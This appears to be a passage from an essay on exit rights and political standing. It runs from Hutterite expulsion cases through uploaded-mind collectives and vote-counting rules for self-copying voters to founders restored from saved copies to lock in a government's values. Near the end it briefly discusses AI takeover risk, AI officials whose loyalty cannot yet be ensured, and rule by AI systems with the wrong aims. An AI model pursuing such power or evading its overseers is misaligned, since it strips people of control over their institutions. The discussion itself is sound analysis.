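In the first case, *Hofer v. Hofer*, several members expelled from a Manitoba colony for converting to another denomination, the Radio Church of God, sought a share of the colony's assets. Esau (2003), in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, reports that the Supreme Court upheld the expulsions and ruled that the former members had no claim. The majority saw the colony as an arm of the church, not as a business whose members were entitled to its profits. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church cannot make rules that in effect take this freedom away.

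The second case, *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (Supreme Court of Canada, 1992), began with a dispute over a pig feeder. Daniel Hofer Sr., of Lakeside Colony in Manitoba, said he had invented the feeder, but another colony had patented a similar one. Lakeside told him to stop making his, and he refused. At a meeting of the voting members, who were all men, the chairman proposed that Hofer eat and worship apart from the others for a time. Hofer refused this too. By Hutterite custom, a member who refuses his punishment expels himself, so the meeting told him, without a formal vote, that he was no longer a member. The colony considered that three of his sons had lost their membership by supporting him, and it told three younger supporters, who were not yet members, to leave. It then asked the courts to remove all seven.

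Two lower courts ruled for the colony, but the Supreme Court ruled for Hofer's group by six votes to one. The majority said courts could check only whether a voluntary association had followed its own rules, including well-established customs, and had acted fairly and in good faith when it expelled someone, not whether its reasons were good. Fairness required notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it, and an unbiased tribunal. Hofer did not get proper notice before the first meeting, and the colony held a second meeting ten days later only to see whether he would repent. The other six got no notice at all. The majority accepted that proper notice might have changed nothing, but said the law still required it.

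Justice McLachlin disagreed. She thought Hofer and the others had freely expelled themselves, because they had known what would follow if they persisted. Since the decision was the members' own, she reasoned, the colony did not have to give them notice of it.

After the members' victory, Lakeside gave proper notice and expelled them again, and in 1994 a Manitoba court upheld the expulsions. Esau notes that the members received no share of the colony's assets, although they had lived there all their lives.

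It is doubtful how much Hofer knowingly agreed to. Although he had once been the colony's secretary, Longhofer's *All Things in Common?* reports that he testified he first saw the church's constitution in 1987, when his lawyer showed it to him. Expelled members can also lose their families as well as their property. According to Longhofer, Hutterite marriage vows require that if someone has to leave, their spouse and children stay with the community.

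People who left in large numbers did better. After the 1992 judgment, the hundred or so colonies in Manitoba split almost evenly over whether their senior elder had lost a vote of confidence, and both sides claimed to be the true church. Esau explains that their leaders eventually agreed to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. In two American cases arising from the same split, the courts refused to decide who owned the property because that would have meant settling a religious dispute.

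### What the freedom to leave can justify

Neither judgment stopped anyone from leaving a colony, and the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the freedom to leave matters most. As Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another. A community need not value individual freedom, but it must never force anyone to join or stay. He holds that the right to leave is a person's only fundamental right, and that people have it whether or not their community recognises it. As long as members are free to leave, he thinks the state should not interfere in the community's internal affairs.

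This view allows people to live in ways that outsiders dislike. It would also protect communal property, which might not survive if everyone who left could claim a full share. The members who contributed most would have a reason to leave first, and the colony might have to sell land to pay them.

Fagan objects that having a right to leave is different from being able to use it. People learn from their community how to think about a decision like leaving, and for some women the option does not really exist. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a similar argument in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). A girl whose community gives her little schooling and marries her off early may have more reason to leave than her brother but much less chance of doing so, and she may find the idea unthinkable. Leaving can also add to a person's financial and emotional distress, according to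 *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022).

Other theorists give exit a smaller role. Marlies Galenkamp contrasts Kukathas with Will Kymlicka, who thinks that groups may not restrict their members' basic liberties but is wary of using state power to stop them. Kymlicka treats dissenters' ability to leave as only one of several things to consider before the state intervenes. This seems closer to the truth, because some dissenters want to stay. Hofer was always free to leave Lakeside, but he wanted to remain there and have a fair hearing, which a right of exit could not give him.

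Exit can also help the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman says that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Organisations lose money or labour when people leave, so the threat of exit gives managers a reason to listen to complaints. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which went on giving poor service after lorries had taken much of its business. The state covered its losses, so it could afford to lose customers, and the ones who left were those who would have complained most.

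A colony gains property per head when people leave with nothing. If a hundred members own $10 million of land in common and ten leave, the land per remaining member rises from $100,000 to about $111,000. But the colony also loses ten trained workers, and raising their replacements takes about twenty years. Avoiding this loss is probably its main economic reason to keep its members content.

### What an uploaded member would need

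Nobody has left a digital collective, so we can only infer how these cases apply to uploads. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that what a right of exit amounts to depends on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person leaving. All three could be very different for uploads. Suppose a collective of uploads has adopted Lakeside's rules, and Nora, an engineer, wants to leave.

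A Hutterite who leaves with nothing can sleep on a friend's floor, but an upload needs a computer to run at all. If the collective owns every computer Nora can use, she can leave only by being switched off. Even if it let her keep her wages, and she earned 10 per cent more than it cost to run her, she would have to work for ten months to pay for one month outside.

Nora would also need her own saved state, because she would leave by starting a copy of her current mind somewhere else. Hutterite colonies own all their members' property, however the members obtained it. If a court treated the files that make up Nora as property, a collective with this rule would own her. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. The collective could accuse Nora of stealing its files, while she could accuse it of holding her prisoner.

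Esau points out that departing Hutterites take only their skills, unless the colony makes them a gift. Nora's skills, though, might come from an expensive training programme that the collective had tested on hundreds of copies. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict an individual copy's freedom to sell valuable intellectual property that it embodies, because otherwise too few people would invest in training.

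If the collective had spent $10 million training a lineage of a thousand copies, Nora's share would be $10,000, and it could fairly ask her to pay this before she left. But she could then make a thousand copies of herself and undercut the collective, so a fee for each copy she ran would be fairer. It would be much worse if the collective insisted on taking the skills back. The only sure way to do this might be to reset her to her state before the training, which would also erase her decision to leave.

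After Nora left, the collective might still have older saved states of her. It could start copies from them to do her old job, to answer questions about her plans, or to rehearse arguments against her, as an enemy might with a guard's stolen state. Nora would need assurance that the collective had deleted these states, but a promise would be very hard to check.

A member who wanted to leave could not ask the collective to delete copies of her that were already running, because they would be people in their own right and might want to stay. But the collective could threaten to treat them badly if she left. She might then stay for their sake, as a Hutterite might stay to avoid losing a husband and children.

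### Replacing a leaver with her earlier self

Lakeside had to choose between keeping Hofer and expelling him. A colony of uploads could have expelled the Hofer who was quarrelling about the feeder and restarted a copy of him saved the previous year, who would have had nearly all the same skills and no grievance.

A collective that kept saved copies of its members could lose much less than an ordinary firm when people leave. Suppose a collective of a hundred uploaded engineers abolishes their free time, and thirty of them leave in protest. An ordinary firm would lose nearly a third of its output until it had found and trained replacements. The collective could restart the thirty from copies saved the week before the announcement and return to full strength the same day. It would lose only what they had learned since those copies were made.

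Like the Nigerian railway, the collective could then safely ignore departures. Its position would be even stronger than the railway's, because it would replace the people who left with earlier versions of them. Its strongest critics would therefore be replaced by versions who had nothing to complain about yet.

The restarted engineers might also decide to leave when they heard about the cut to their free time. But the collective could experiment on copies of them, trying a smaller cut on one set and a more tactful announcement on another, until it found the harshest terms that nobody would leave over. A human employer has to guess these terms and suffers the consequences if the guess is wrong.

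None of this would violate the right Kukathas describes. The thirty who left would be free, and nobody would force the restarted copies to stay. But the collective would no longer have to treat its members well to keep their labour, so exit would do little for those who stayed.

Members who left might still hurt the collective by taking their skills with them. Thirty experienced engineers could sell the same work to the collective's customers and say publicly why they had left. A collective that could easily replace its members might therefore let them go but try hard to restrict what they did and said afterwards.

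### A million agreements from one person

A collective could avoid the problem of leavers by choosing members who would never want to leave. Bostrom and Shulman say that no digital mind capable of informed consent should be made to work without it, but that consent may not be enough to protect such minds. Someone may have engineered the consent, or an unusually compliant individual might copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass in response to market demand for workers who would accept anything.

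Suppose an employer offers 1,000 different uploads a contract with no free time and no right to leave. One of them accepts and 999 refuse. The employer doesn't need to threaten or lie to anyone, or change anyone's mind, because it can copy the one who accepted until there are a million of her, which takes about twenty doublings. If the others don't copy themselves, 99.9 per cent of the uploads then running will have agreed to the contract, even though only 0.1 per cent of the original people did.

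The million copies matter morally, because if the contract is harmful it harms a million people. As evidence that the contract is acceptable, however, they count for almost nothing. The employer has heard a thousand separate opinions, and repeating one of them a million times doesn't add another. (How many votes the copies should have is a different problem.)

The employer might not need to find a compliant person. Suppose Nora would almost always refuse the contract, but each fresh copy of her has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting it, perhaps because of a passing mood. If the employer asks 1,000 copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will accept. If it asks 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. It can then delete the copies who refused and make more of the one who agreed. That copy did consent, and she may have understood the contract perfectly, but a court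 that saw only her signature would not know how many other copies of Nora had refused.

Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design a digital mind with particular motives. Hutterite parents, after all, bring up their children in the hope that they will choose baptism as adults. But parents can't try 5,000 upbringings on the same child and keep only the one that worked. Bostrom and Shulman add that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. This seems right, because someone who can select minds for agreement can create ones that agree to almost anything.

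Competition from a million tireless workers might eventually force some of the 999 to sign too. The share of original people who had consented would then rise, even though the contract had not improved.

### Possible safeguards

The fair procedure that the Lakeside majority required would be the least intrusive safeguard, but the rules would need some changes for uploads. If a collective ran at a hundred times human speed, ten days' notice in its own time would last less than two and a half hours outside, hardly enough for a human lawyer to read the file. The collective could also pause a member for her entire notice period. And a tribunal made up of copies of her accuser would not be impartial. Even with better rules, a collective could do what Lakeside did and expel the same people again by the proper procedure.

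The law could also guarantee every leaver enough money to start again, such as a year's running costs. This would be much less than a full share of the assets, so it would be less likely to break up the collective. But if each copy were entitled to a year's costs, a member could make a hundred copies of herself just before leaving and claim a hundred years' worth. If each lineage had to share one year's costs, a hundred copies who left together would each get enough for less than four days.

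An outside custodian could stop a collective from restarting people who had left by holding all its members' saved states and releasing them only with the member's permission. Departures would then hurt the collective again, so it would have a reason to listen to complaints. But this would fail if the collective kept a secret copy. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor even privately owned computers if they could house digital minds, but this would give whoever did the monitoring a great deal of power.

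Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could observe the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. For example, before a year of loyalty training became permanent, a copy of Nora saved before she joined could spend a week with the trained Nora and decide whether to allow it. This would be a good defence against engineered consent, because the collective would not yet have influenced the earlier Nora.

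But the same power could trap her. If Nora decided to leave after ten years, the collective could start a copy from her fifth year, when she was still devoted to it, and ask that copy to veto the change. To prevent this, the veto would have to apply only to changes that other people had made to her, not to conclusions she had reached herself. Persuasion and training fall between the two, so people would often dispute which changes counted.

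None of these measures would stop an employer from searching for compliant people and copying them. Regulators could limit how many copies of one person may work under terms that most people refuse. With a limit of 1,000 copies, the employer in the example would need 1,000 compliant people to get its million workers, and would have to approach roughly a million people to find them. The search would be slower and more expensive, but still possible.

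Minimum terms that nobody could sign away, such as some free time and a funded right to leave, would work better because there would be less to gain from finding people willing to accept worse terms. But they would stop some people from living as they sincerely wanted to, as a law against communal property would for most Hutterites. They would also need an outside authority strong enough to enforce them. A court could impose them on a colony or a company, but if the collective were itself the government, its members would have nobody to appeal to.

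## An election in which voters can copy themselves

People with no court to appeal to may still be able to vote their rulers out. This protection depends on counting voters, and copying makes that difficult. Suppose a country with a million voters, some biological and some uploaded, holds a referendum on a new law. On the morning of the vote, 520,000 oppose the law and 480,000 support it. Iris, an uploaded supporter, then makes 40,001 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote, the law passes by 520,001 to 520,000.

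Iris might not need many computers to do this. If each copy took a minute to vote, 56 computers, each running one copy at a time, could run them all in twelve hours of polling. The copies wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable either. If one in a hundred changed her mind and voted against the law, Iris would need only about 800 more copies.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. They had already defended this idea in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which imagines that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict reproduction, because a few irresponsible parents could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. If people could duplicate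 themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Imposing such limits on digital minds need not be prejudice if we would accept them for ourselves.

This is a good argument for some limit, but it doesn't establish which one. A rule that stops Iris might also harm a copy who has long lived her own life. Suppose June, another voter, branched off from Iris thirty years ago. June now has a different job, a husband and opposite politics, and she opposes the law.

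### Counting copies, lineages or shares

Giving every copy a vote treats June like her neighbours, but it favours the side with more computers. Opponents of the law could reverse the result, within the rules, by adding two copies of their own, and both sides could keep adding copies until one ran out of money. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could eventually become a huge majority, and democratic principles would then entitle them to control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

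Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* proposes counting original biological people instead. An upload inherits its original's vote, and any copies must share that vote or decide who uses it. Iris could then add no votes by copying herself, and the law would fail by about 40,000 votes. Dearnaley thinks this rule fits people's sense of fairness. Denying uploads a vote altogether would not work, in Dearnaley's view, because people who planned to upload would campaign against becoming second-class citizens.

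The rule favours biological people and anyone who never makes copies. If, as Hanson expects, most uploads were copies of about a thousand people, billions of uploads might share about a thousand votes. The rule would also let Iris deprive June of any say, because the 40,001 new copies would always outvote June if the lineage decided by majority how to cast its one vote.

Dividing the vote among the copies would at least give June's opinion some weight, but how much would depend on how the law divided it. Suppose Iris and June each have half a vote. If all members of a lineage get equal shares, Iris's new copies reduce June's share to 1/40,003 of a vote. If Iris must instead share her own half with her new copies, June keeps hers. The second method is better, and it is close to Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that the creator of duplicates might have to share her own voting power with them.

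But June would still have half as much say as her neighbours because of how she was created. After twenty successive copyings, each halving the vote, the newest copy would have less than a millionth of a vote. And if a dead copy's share went back to her creator, Iris could double her vote by killing June.

People could evade both rules by making minds with no single original. A laboratory might build an upload from data on thousands of people and claim to have founded a new lineage. Lawmakers could refuse such minds a vote unless making one was as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child. This would stop the laboratory from packing the electorate, but it would deny people a vote because of how someone else made them.

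That seems to conflict with Shulman and Bostrom's own principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes the same point about welfare payments, since few people think it unfair that disabled people receive benefits that others do not. But those benefits go to people who need more, and June needs a vote as much as her neighbours do.

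### Weighting votes by speed or difference

A government's four-year term would feel like forty years to an upload running at ten times human speed. Such an upload seems to have more at stake in an election, which is a reason to give it more votes. But if votes increased in proportion to speed, Iris could get 40,002 votes without copying herself, by running 40,002 times as fast as a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than ours. They cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an upload's speed would at first take about twice as much hardware. At moderate speeds, gaining a vote by running faster would therefore take about as much hardware as gaining one by copying.

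The law could weight each vote by the voter's average speed over several years, so that nobody could gain by speeding up on polling day. The rich would still have more votes than the poor. If June could afford to run only at a tenth of human speed, she would have a tenth of a vote, even though the law would bind her as much as anyone else.

Officials could also give more weight to voters whose minds are unlike anyone else's. They might measure this by how much extra data they would need to reconstruct a voter's mind from all the others. Iris's identical copies would have almost no weight, while June would have nearly a full vote. The idea is appealing because identical copies, like the million who accepted the employer's contract, add no new opinion.

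Iris could respond by giving each copy a different favourite colour, a different accent and a few random childhood memories, without changing their politics. If these changes earned each copy a hundredth of a vote, she could win with about four million copies. Measuring only political opinions would be harder to cheat but less fair, because ordinary people who agreed with one another would have weaker votes than cranks.

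It would also require the state to examine every voter's mind. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), which discusses AI systems that might one day qualify as persons, draws on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that a liberal state should not make anyone's standing depend on an inspection of their inner life. The argument is about tests for consciousness, but a scan before every election would be at least as intrusive.

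### Separate chambers

Biological and digital citizens could vote separately, and a law would pass only if both groups approved it. Suppose 900,000 of the original voters are biological and oppose the law by 480,000 to 420,000, while the 100,000 uploads favour it by 60,000 to 40,000. Iris's copies would enlarge the majority among the uploads, but the law would still fail because the biological voters rejected it.

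This arrangement protects biological people even if uploads come to outnumber them a thousand to one, but it does not protect uploads from one another. If the uploads had opposed the law by 60,000 to 40,000, Iris's copies would have reversed their decision. June would have a full vote among the uploads, but it would count for less as the number of uploads grew. Since either group could block any change, the arrangement would also favour people who were content with existing laws.

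Voters could change the result by changing groups. If 60,001 biological opponents of the law uploaded themselves, the remaining biological voters would approve it by one vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask, without answering, whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live under two, as separate peoples do, and whether individuals could opt into the other group's constitution. A right to switch would make the two groups less like castes, but it would also let people move to the group where their votes were most useful.

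Shulman and Bostrom suggest protecting humans in another way, by creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold humans' rights. This uses Iris's method for a better cause. The new voters might sincerely support the arrangement, but whoever designed their motives would have decided the elections in advance.

### Waiting periods and licences

Most democracies make children wait about eighteen years to vote, and they could make copies wait too. Iris's new copies would then miss the referendum, while June would have a full vote. No other restriction on copies' votes both stops Iris and treats June as an equal.

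Its main weakness is that Iris could plan ahead. If copies had to wait eighteen calendar years, she could pause 40,001 of them and wake them on polling day with their opinions unchanged. If they had to live through eighteen years of experience, she could run them at a hundred times human speed and have them ready in 66 days. The law would have to require both, and restart the count whenever someone reset a copy. The copies would then have to live through all eighteen years, and some would come to disagree with Iris. But if they earned enough to pay for their own hardware, waiting would cost her nothing, and a patient lineage could still take over the electorate.

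A government could instead limit copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom mention a quota of reproductive permits, or a bond that parents would have to post to cover a new mind's needs. A quota would stop Iris from lawfully making 40,001 copies, while a bond would only make them more expensive. But quotas would give whoever issued the permits a lot of power. A government that expected to lose the referendum could license 40,001 copies of one of its own supporters. Equal quotas for all citizens, or a lottery, would be safer than leaving the choice to officials.

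Iris might also make copies in secret. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. Such a limit is easier to defend for new copies than for old ones. A new copy of Iris remembers deciding to break the law, so she is not as innocent as a child whose parents committed a crime. But if June had been an illegal copy, it would be hard to justify denying her a vote thirty years later.

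Licensing combined with a waiting period seems the least unfair of these systems, because it burdens people who want more copies of themselves instead of permanently limiting the votes of copies who had no say in their own creation. Enforcing it would be expensive, though, because inspectors would have to find unlicensed copies on private computers. If they failed, the country would have either a large class of people without votes or an amnesty that rewarded illegal copying.

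### Voters who merge and split

So far every voter has been one person on polling day. Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will, which he described earlier in a blog post, *how robots and monsters might break* (2015). They are a problem for any system of individual rights, because such systems need stable, countable individuals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a being contains, and so how many votes it should have.

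The proposed rules would give very different answers. In this table, the ten voters who merge are unrelated and start with one vote each.

| Rule | Ten voters merge into one mind | One voter splits into ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vote per copy | One vote | Ten votes |
| Vote per lineage | One vote, or ten if the mind inherits from all ten originals | One vote between them |
| Vote split among copies | Ten votes | A tenth of a vote each |
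| Weighted by speed | One vote, multiplied by its speed | Ten votes, multiplied by their speed |
| Weighted by dissimilarity | About one vote | About one vote between them at first, then more as they diverge |
| Waiting period | One vote | One vote at first, then ten |
| Licensed copying | One vote | Ten votes if all nine new copies have licences |
| Separate chambers | Depends on the rule within each chamber | Depends on the rule within each chamber |

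If minds lose votes by merging and gain them by splitting, they have a reason to split the day before an election and merge again the day after. A waiting period would prevent this, provided the new parts had to live apart throughout. Separate chambers would have the further problem that a biological brain closely linked to an upload might belong in either or neither.

Dividing the vote among copies is the only rule in the table under which merging and splitting never change the total number of votes. But a mind formed from ten people would cast all ten votes the same way, even if some of the ten would have disagreed. A rich upload could also merge with a thousand poor ones, keep control of the resulting mind, and cast 1,001 votes. Laws against buying votes would have to cover such mergers, and a court might find it hard to tell whether a merger was genuine or bought.

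### Equal votes and unequal power

Even if every person had one vote, some groups could have power far out of proportion to their size. Suppose a million people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Each vote moves the margin by one in either direction, so the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of a million, or 1,000 votes. The margin will be less than 2,000 votes in about 95 per cent of ballots.

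If 2,000 people who always vote together joined this electorate, they would have only 0.2 per cent of the votes but would decide about 95 per cent of the ballots. They would also be on the winning side in half of the remaining ballots, so they would get what they want nearly 98 per cent of the time. One extra independent voter would break a tie in only about one ballot in 1,250.

The geneticist Lionel Penrose described the power of such blocs in 1946. He proposed giving each nation in a world assembly votes in proportion to the square root of its population. In the coin-toss model, a citizen's chance of deciding how her own nation votes falls with the square root of its population, so this weighting would give citizens of large and small nations equal power. Under the same rule, a bloc of 2,000 people would have about 45 votes and decide about 4 per cent of ballots. But Penrose's reasoning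 assumes a bloc's members vote among themselves first. If the 2,000 are copies who all follow one leader, only the leader has any voting power for the rule to equalise.

The coin-toss model is misleading because the same events influence many real voters, who rarely divide so evenly. The original margin in Iris's referendum was 40,000, which a bloc of 2,000 could not have overturned. A million coin-tossers would practically never produce a margin that large, because it is forty standard deviations from a tie.

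Suppose instead that public opinion varies, so that the share of yes votes averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The margin then has a standard deviation of about 100,000 votes, and the bloc decides the result less than 2 per cent of the time. It is still 2,000 times as likely as a single voter to be decisive, but this is only in proportion to its size. Giving it only 45 votes would be very unfair to its members.

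The model also assumes that nobody else organises. A rival bloc of 2,000 that always voted the other way would cancel out the first one. Small blocs are therefore most dangerous when the public is evenly divided and no rival bloc exists, as might happen in a referendum on a technical question that few people care about. Lineages of uploads would be well placed to exploit such votes, since their members would agree easily and could all be sure to turn out.

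### Who belongs to the electorate

The choice between these rules depends partly on why people should have votes. According to the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that applying this principle consistently would give everyone everywhere a vote on everything, because almost any decision might affect anyone.

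The principle does explain why some copies seem to have a weak claim to vote. If Iris plans to delete her new copies at midnight, they have little at stake in a law that takes effect next year, while June may live under it for decades. But dying people also have little time left, and democracies let them vote. The principle also seems to support giving fast uploads more votes, since they would experience more of the law's effects.

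A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who has to obey the law. The police could arrest June without arresting Iris, so the law binds each of them separately, which supports giving every copy a vote. But if a country's law applied to every upload running on its soil, Iris could make copies abroad and transfer them to a closely contested district just before an election.

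Political theorists disagree about what it means to be subject to the law. If it means only that the legal system recognises that someone has legal duties, a government could exclude uploads by refusing to recognise them, and the principle would give no reason to object. A more demanding version includes only those who can obey the law and judge whether its authority is legitimate. Uploads could do both just as well as their originals, so a government would find it harder to exclude them under this version.

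Others base the right to vote on equal moral status. Rawls holds that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that something could have both powers without being conscious, and would then be a person with valid claims on the state. On this view, an upload's political standing would not depend on whether philosophers ever agreed that software could be conscious.

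That is an important advantage over Shulman and Bostrom's proposed non-discrimination principles, which protect only beings with the same conscious experience. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that someone who believed only biological brains could be conscious could accept those principles and still deny digital minds any rights.

Equal status need not settle how many votes each copy gets. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending existing human rights to artificial persons, because those rights developed among beings who can't duplicate themselves and are roughly equal in power. They also say that the two moral powers belong to a person over a complete life, and doubt that an AI system running for only a few minutes could be a person. That doubt may not apply to copies that Iris made just to vote, since each would remember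 Iris's whole life and have the same sense of justice and plans. It would be safer to deny them votes because of Iris's purpose in making them than because they were not people.

Public opinion may matter more than any of these theories at first. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts' median forecasts were that, once digital minds existed, half of citizens would want to protect them from harm but only 30 per cent would want to give them further civil rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen US states have already considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. Whether such laws covered uploads would depend on how they defined an AI system.

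*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, because this could prevent serious injustices. It adds that some rights might make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote is an obvious example, so a cautious government might protect uploads from harm well before it let them vote. But uploads would be the most likely to suffer from a long delay, and they would have no vote to end it.

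### Whether a group should count as one voter

If 2,000 uploads find a way to keep their majority votes consistent, they can act as a single agent. There is a case for still giving them 2,000 votes, even though the agent has one set of aims and makes one decision, because each member can suffer separately and the police can arrest them one by one. Political parties often act as agents too, and nobody thinks that all the supporters of a well-organised party should share one vote.

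Giving the group an extra vote of its own would be worse. Pettit describes some groups as persons, and if personhood doesn't require consciousness, a well-run group might claim to have both of Rawls's moral powers. The same 2,000 uploads could then form a committee for every purpose and demand a vote for each one. Democracies can avoid this by giving votes only to individual members.

If members merged so completely that a single subject had all their experiences, the law would have nobody else to punish or protect, which is a reason to count them as one voter. A superorganism whose members shared no experiences would still contain many voters, however closely they agreed. But officials would find it much harder to discover how many subjects a group contained than to observe how it behaved, and the group would have a reason to claim whichever number gave it more votes.

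Laws could still limit a group's power without taking away its members' votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that campaign finance laws may need revision, because these laws are based on the assumption that people are bad at coordinating. Secret ballots help in ordinary elections because an employer who can't see how people vote can't easily punish them for it. But a collective that held a member's saved state could start a copy of her, put it in an imitation polling booth, and watch how it voted. Her real ballot would remain secret, but the collective would have a good idea of what was on it. Uploads would therefore need control over their own saved states to keep their votes secret.

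## A government that restores its founders from saved copies

Elections let people change what their government aims at. Founders could use saved copies of their own minds to prevent such changes. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes a scheme in which an institution stores its founders' minds. When its rules don't settle a question, it runs copies of the founders and asks them.

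Suppose Helen wrote most of her country's constitution, which bans slavery, and saved an upload of herself on the day it came into force. Three hundred years later, the courts have to decide whether an employer who resets his uploaded workers every night is keeping slaves. Helen never considered this. The government starts a copy of her from the upload, explains the case to her and enforces her answer.

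The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar scheme in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), except that the stored mind is an AI system built to uphold a constitution. He compares it to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim that people could then build institutions that pursue the same values for millions of years, but they don't predict that anyone will. Such an institution would have to store its values, act on them, keep them from drifting and protect itself from disruption.

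### Storing values and carrying them out

Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented since then, but a stored mind could answer such a question and any follow-up questions.

Keeping the file intact is the easy part of restoring a founder. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next check. If an operator keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance of an error in that bit falls to 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to 0.001 per cent. The operator can repair damaged copies after each check. This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy all five copies in one building, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

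But a stored founder has no power if officials ignore her. Shulman suggests filling the army, the bureaucracy and the police with copies made from tested saved states, and resetting them often. There might be one such official for every other resident. He notes that these officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and putting a copy of himself in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Stalin seems a poor choice of founder for such a government, because he had many of his own colleagues killed and his copies would have had good reason to fear one another.

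Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that copies of a self-interested person can be rivals and that human values drift more than necessary. They therefore expect the staff to be mostly newly designed AI systems, which they think will arrive before uploads. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably loyal. They think an institution that already dominated the world would find this easier than a company racing its competitors, because it would need only human-level systems and could use slow and expensive checks while banning faster rivals. If the attempt failed, they expect rule by AI systems with the wrong aims, not a return to ordinary politics.

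Officials could understand the constitution less well than Helen does, as long as they wanted to do what she would say and had a fair idea of what that was. This is easier to test than a full set of values. An examiner could ask an official to predict Helen's ruling on a case, then start a copy of Helen and compare her ruling with the prediction.

### Telling drift from learning

Officials' jobs require them to learn, and learning might change what they want. The institution could frequently reset staff whose work needs little background, and have copies who know less supervise the others. For example, a weapons researcher may need years of thought, but copies who had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each of her designs.

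Helen's copy also has to learn about the modern world before she can rule on resets. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several signs that learning has changed her values instead of informing them. She might want something that plainly contradicts what she said before. A less informed copy might hear a short, faithful summary of her reasoning and be sure that it broke a rule she never wanted broken. Or her answer might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. For important decisions, the institution would start many copies, brief each one differently and have them compare their conclusions.

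If an argument kept changing the founders' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. It could go further and ban philosophical research, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. Even incoherent values could last if nobody could examine them.

These tests would also flag moral progress. Madison owned slaves. If one copy of him studied two centuries of history and came to favour immediate abolition, a less informed copy might be certain that something had gone wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their methods can block changes that come from reflection, and they hope that few institutions would use them in this way. They also say that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

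### How the old threats would weaken

A world government would have no foreigners to threaten it. Foreigners have ended many governments by conquest, as the Spanish did the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also unsettle a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns before an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw richer and happier societies abroad.

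In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), Caplan argues that without a world government, a totalitarian state will fall dangerously behind unless its future leaders learn from freer countries, but what they see there may demoralise them. Restoring a founder would partly solve this, because she would never have seen those countries, though her engineers would still have to study them.

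Caplan argues that ageing and death force a regime to find successors, and he concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession. In a later post on Econlib (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists such as Gorbachev had inherited it, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. With a saved copy of Stalin, the party could have made that substitution. But officials who had lost their faith by the 1980s might not have carried out his orders, so the regime would have needed to restore earlier copies of them too.

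New technologies have often favored new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop once a society has invented everything important. The changes could stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

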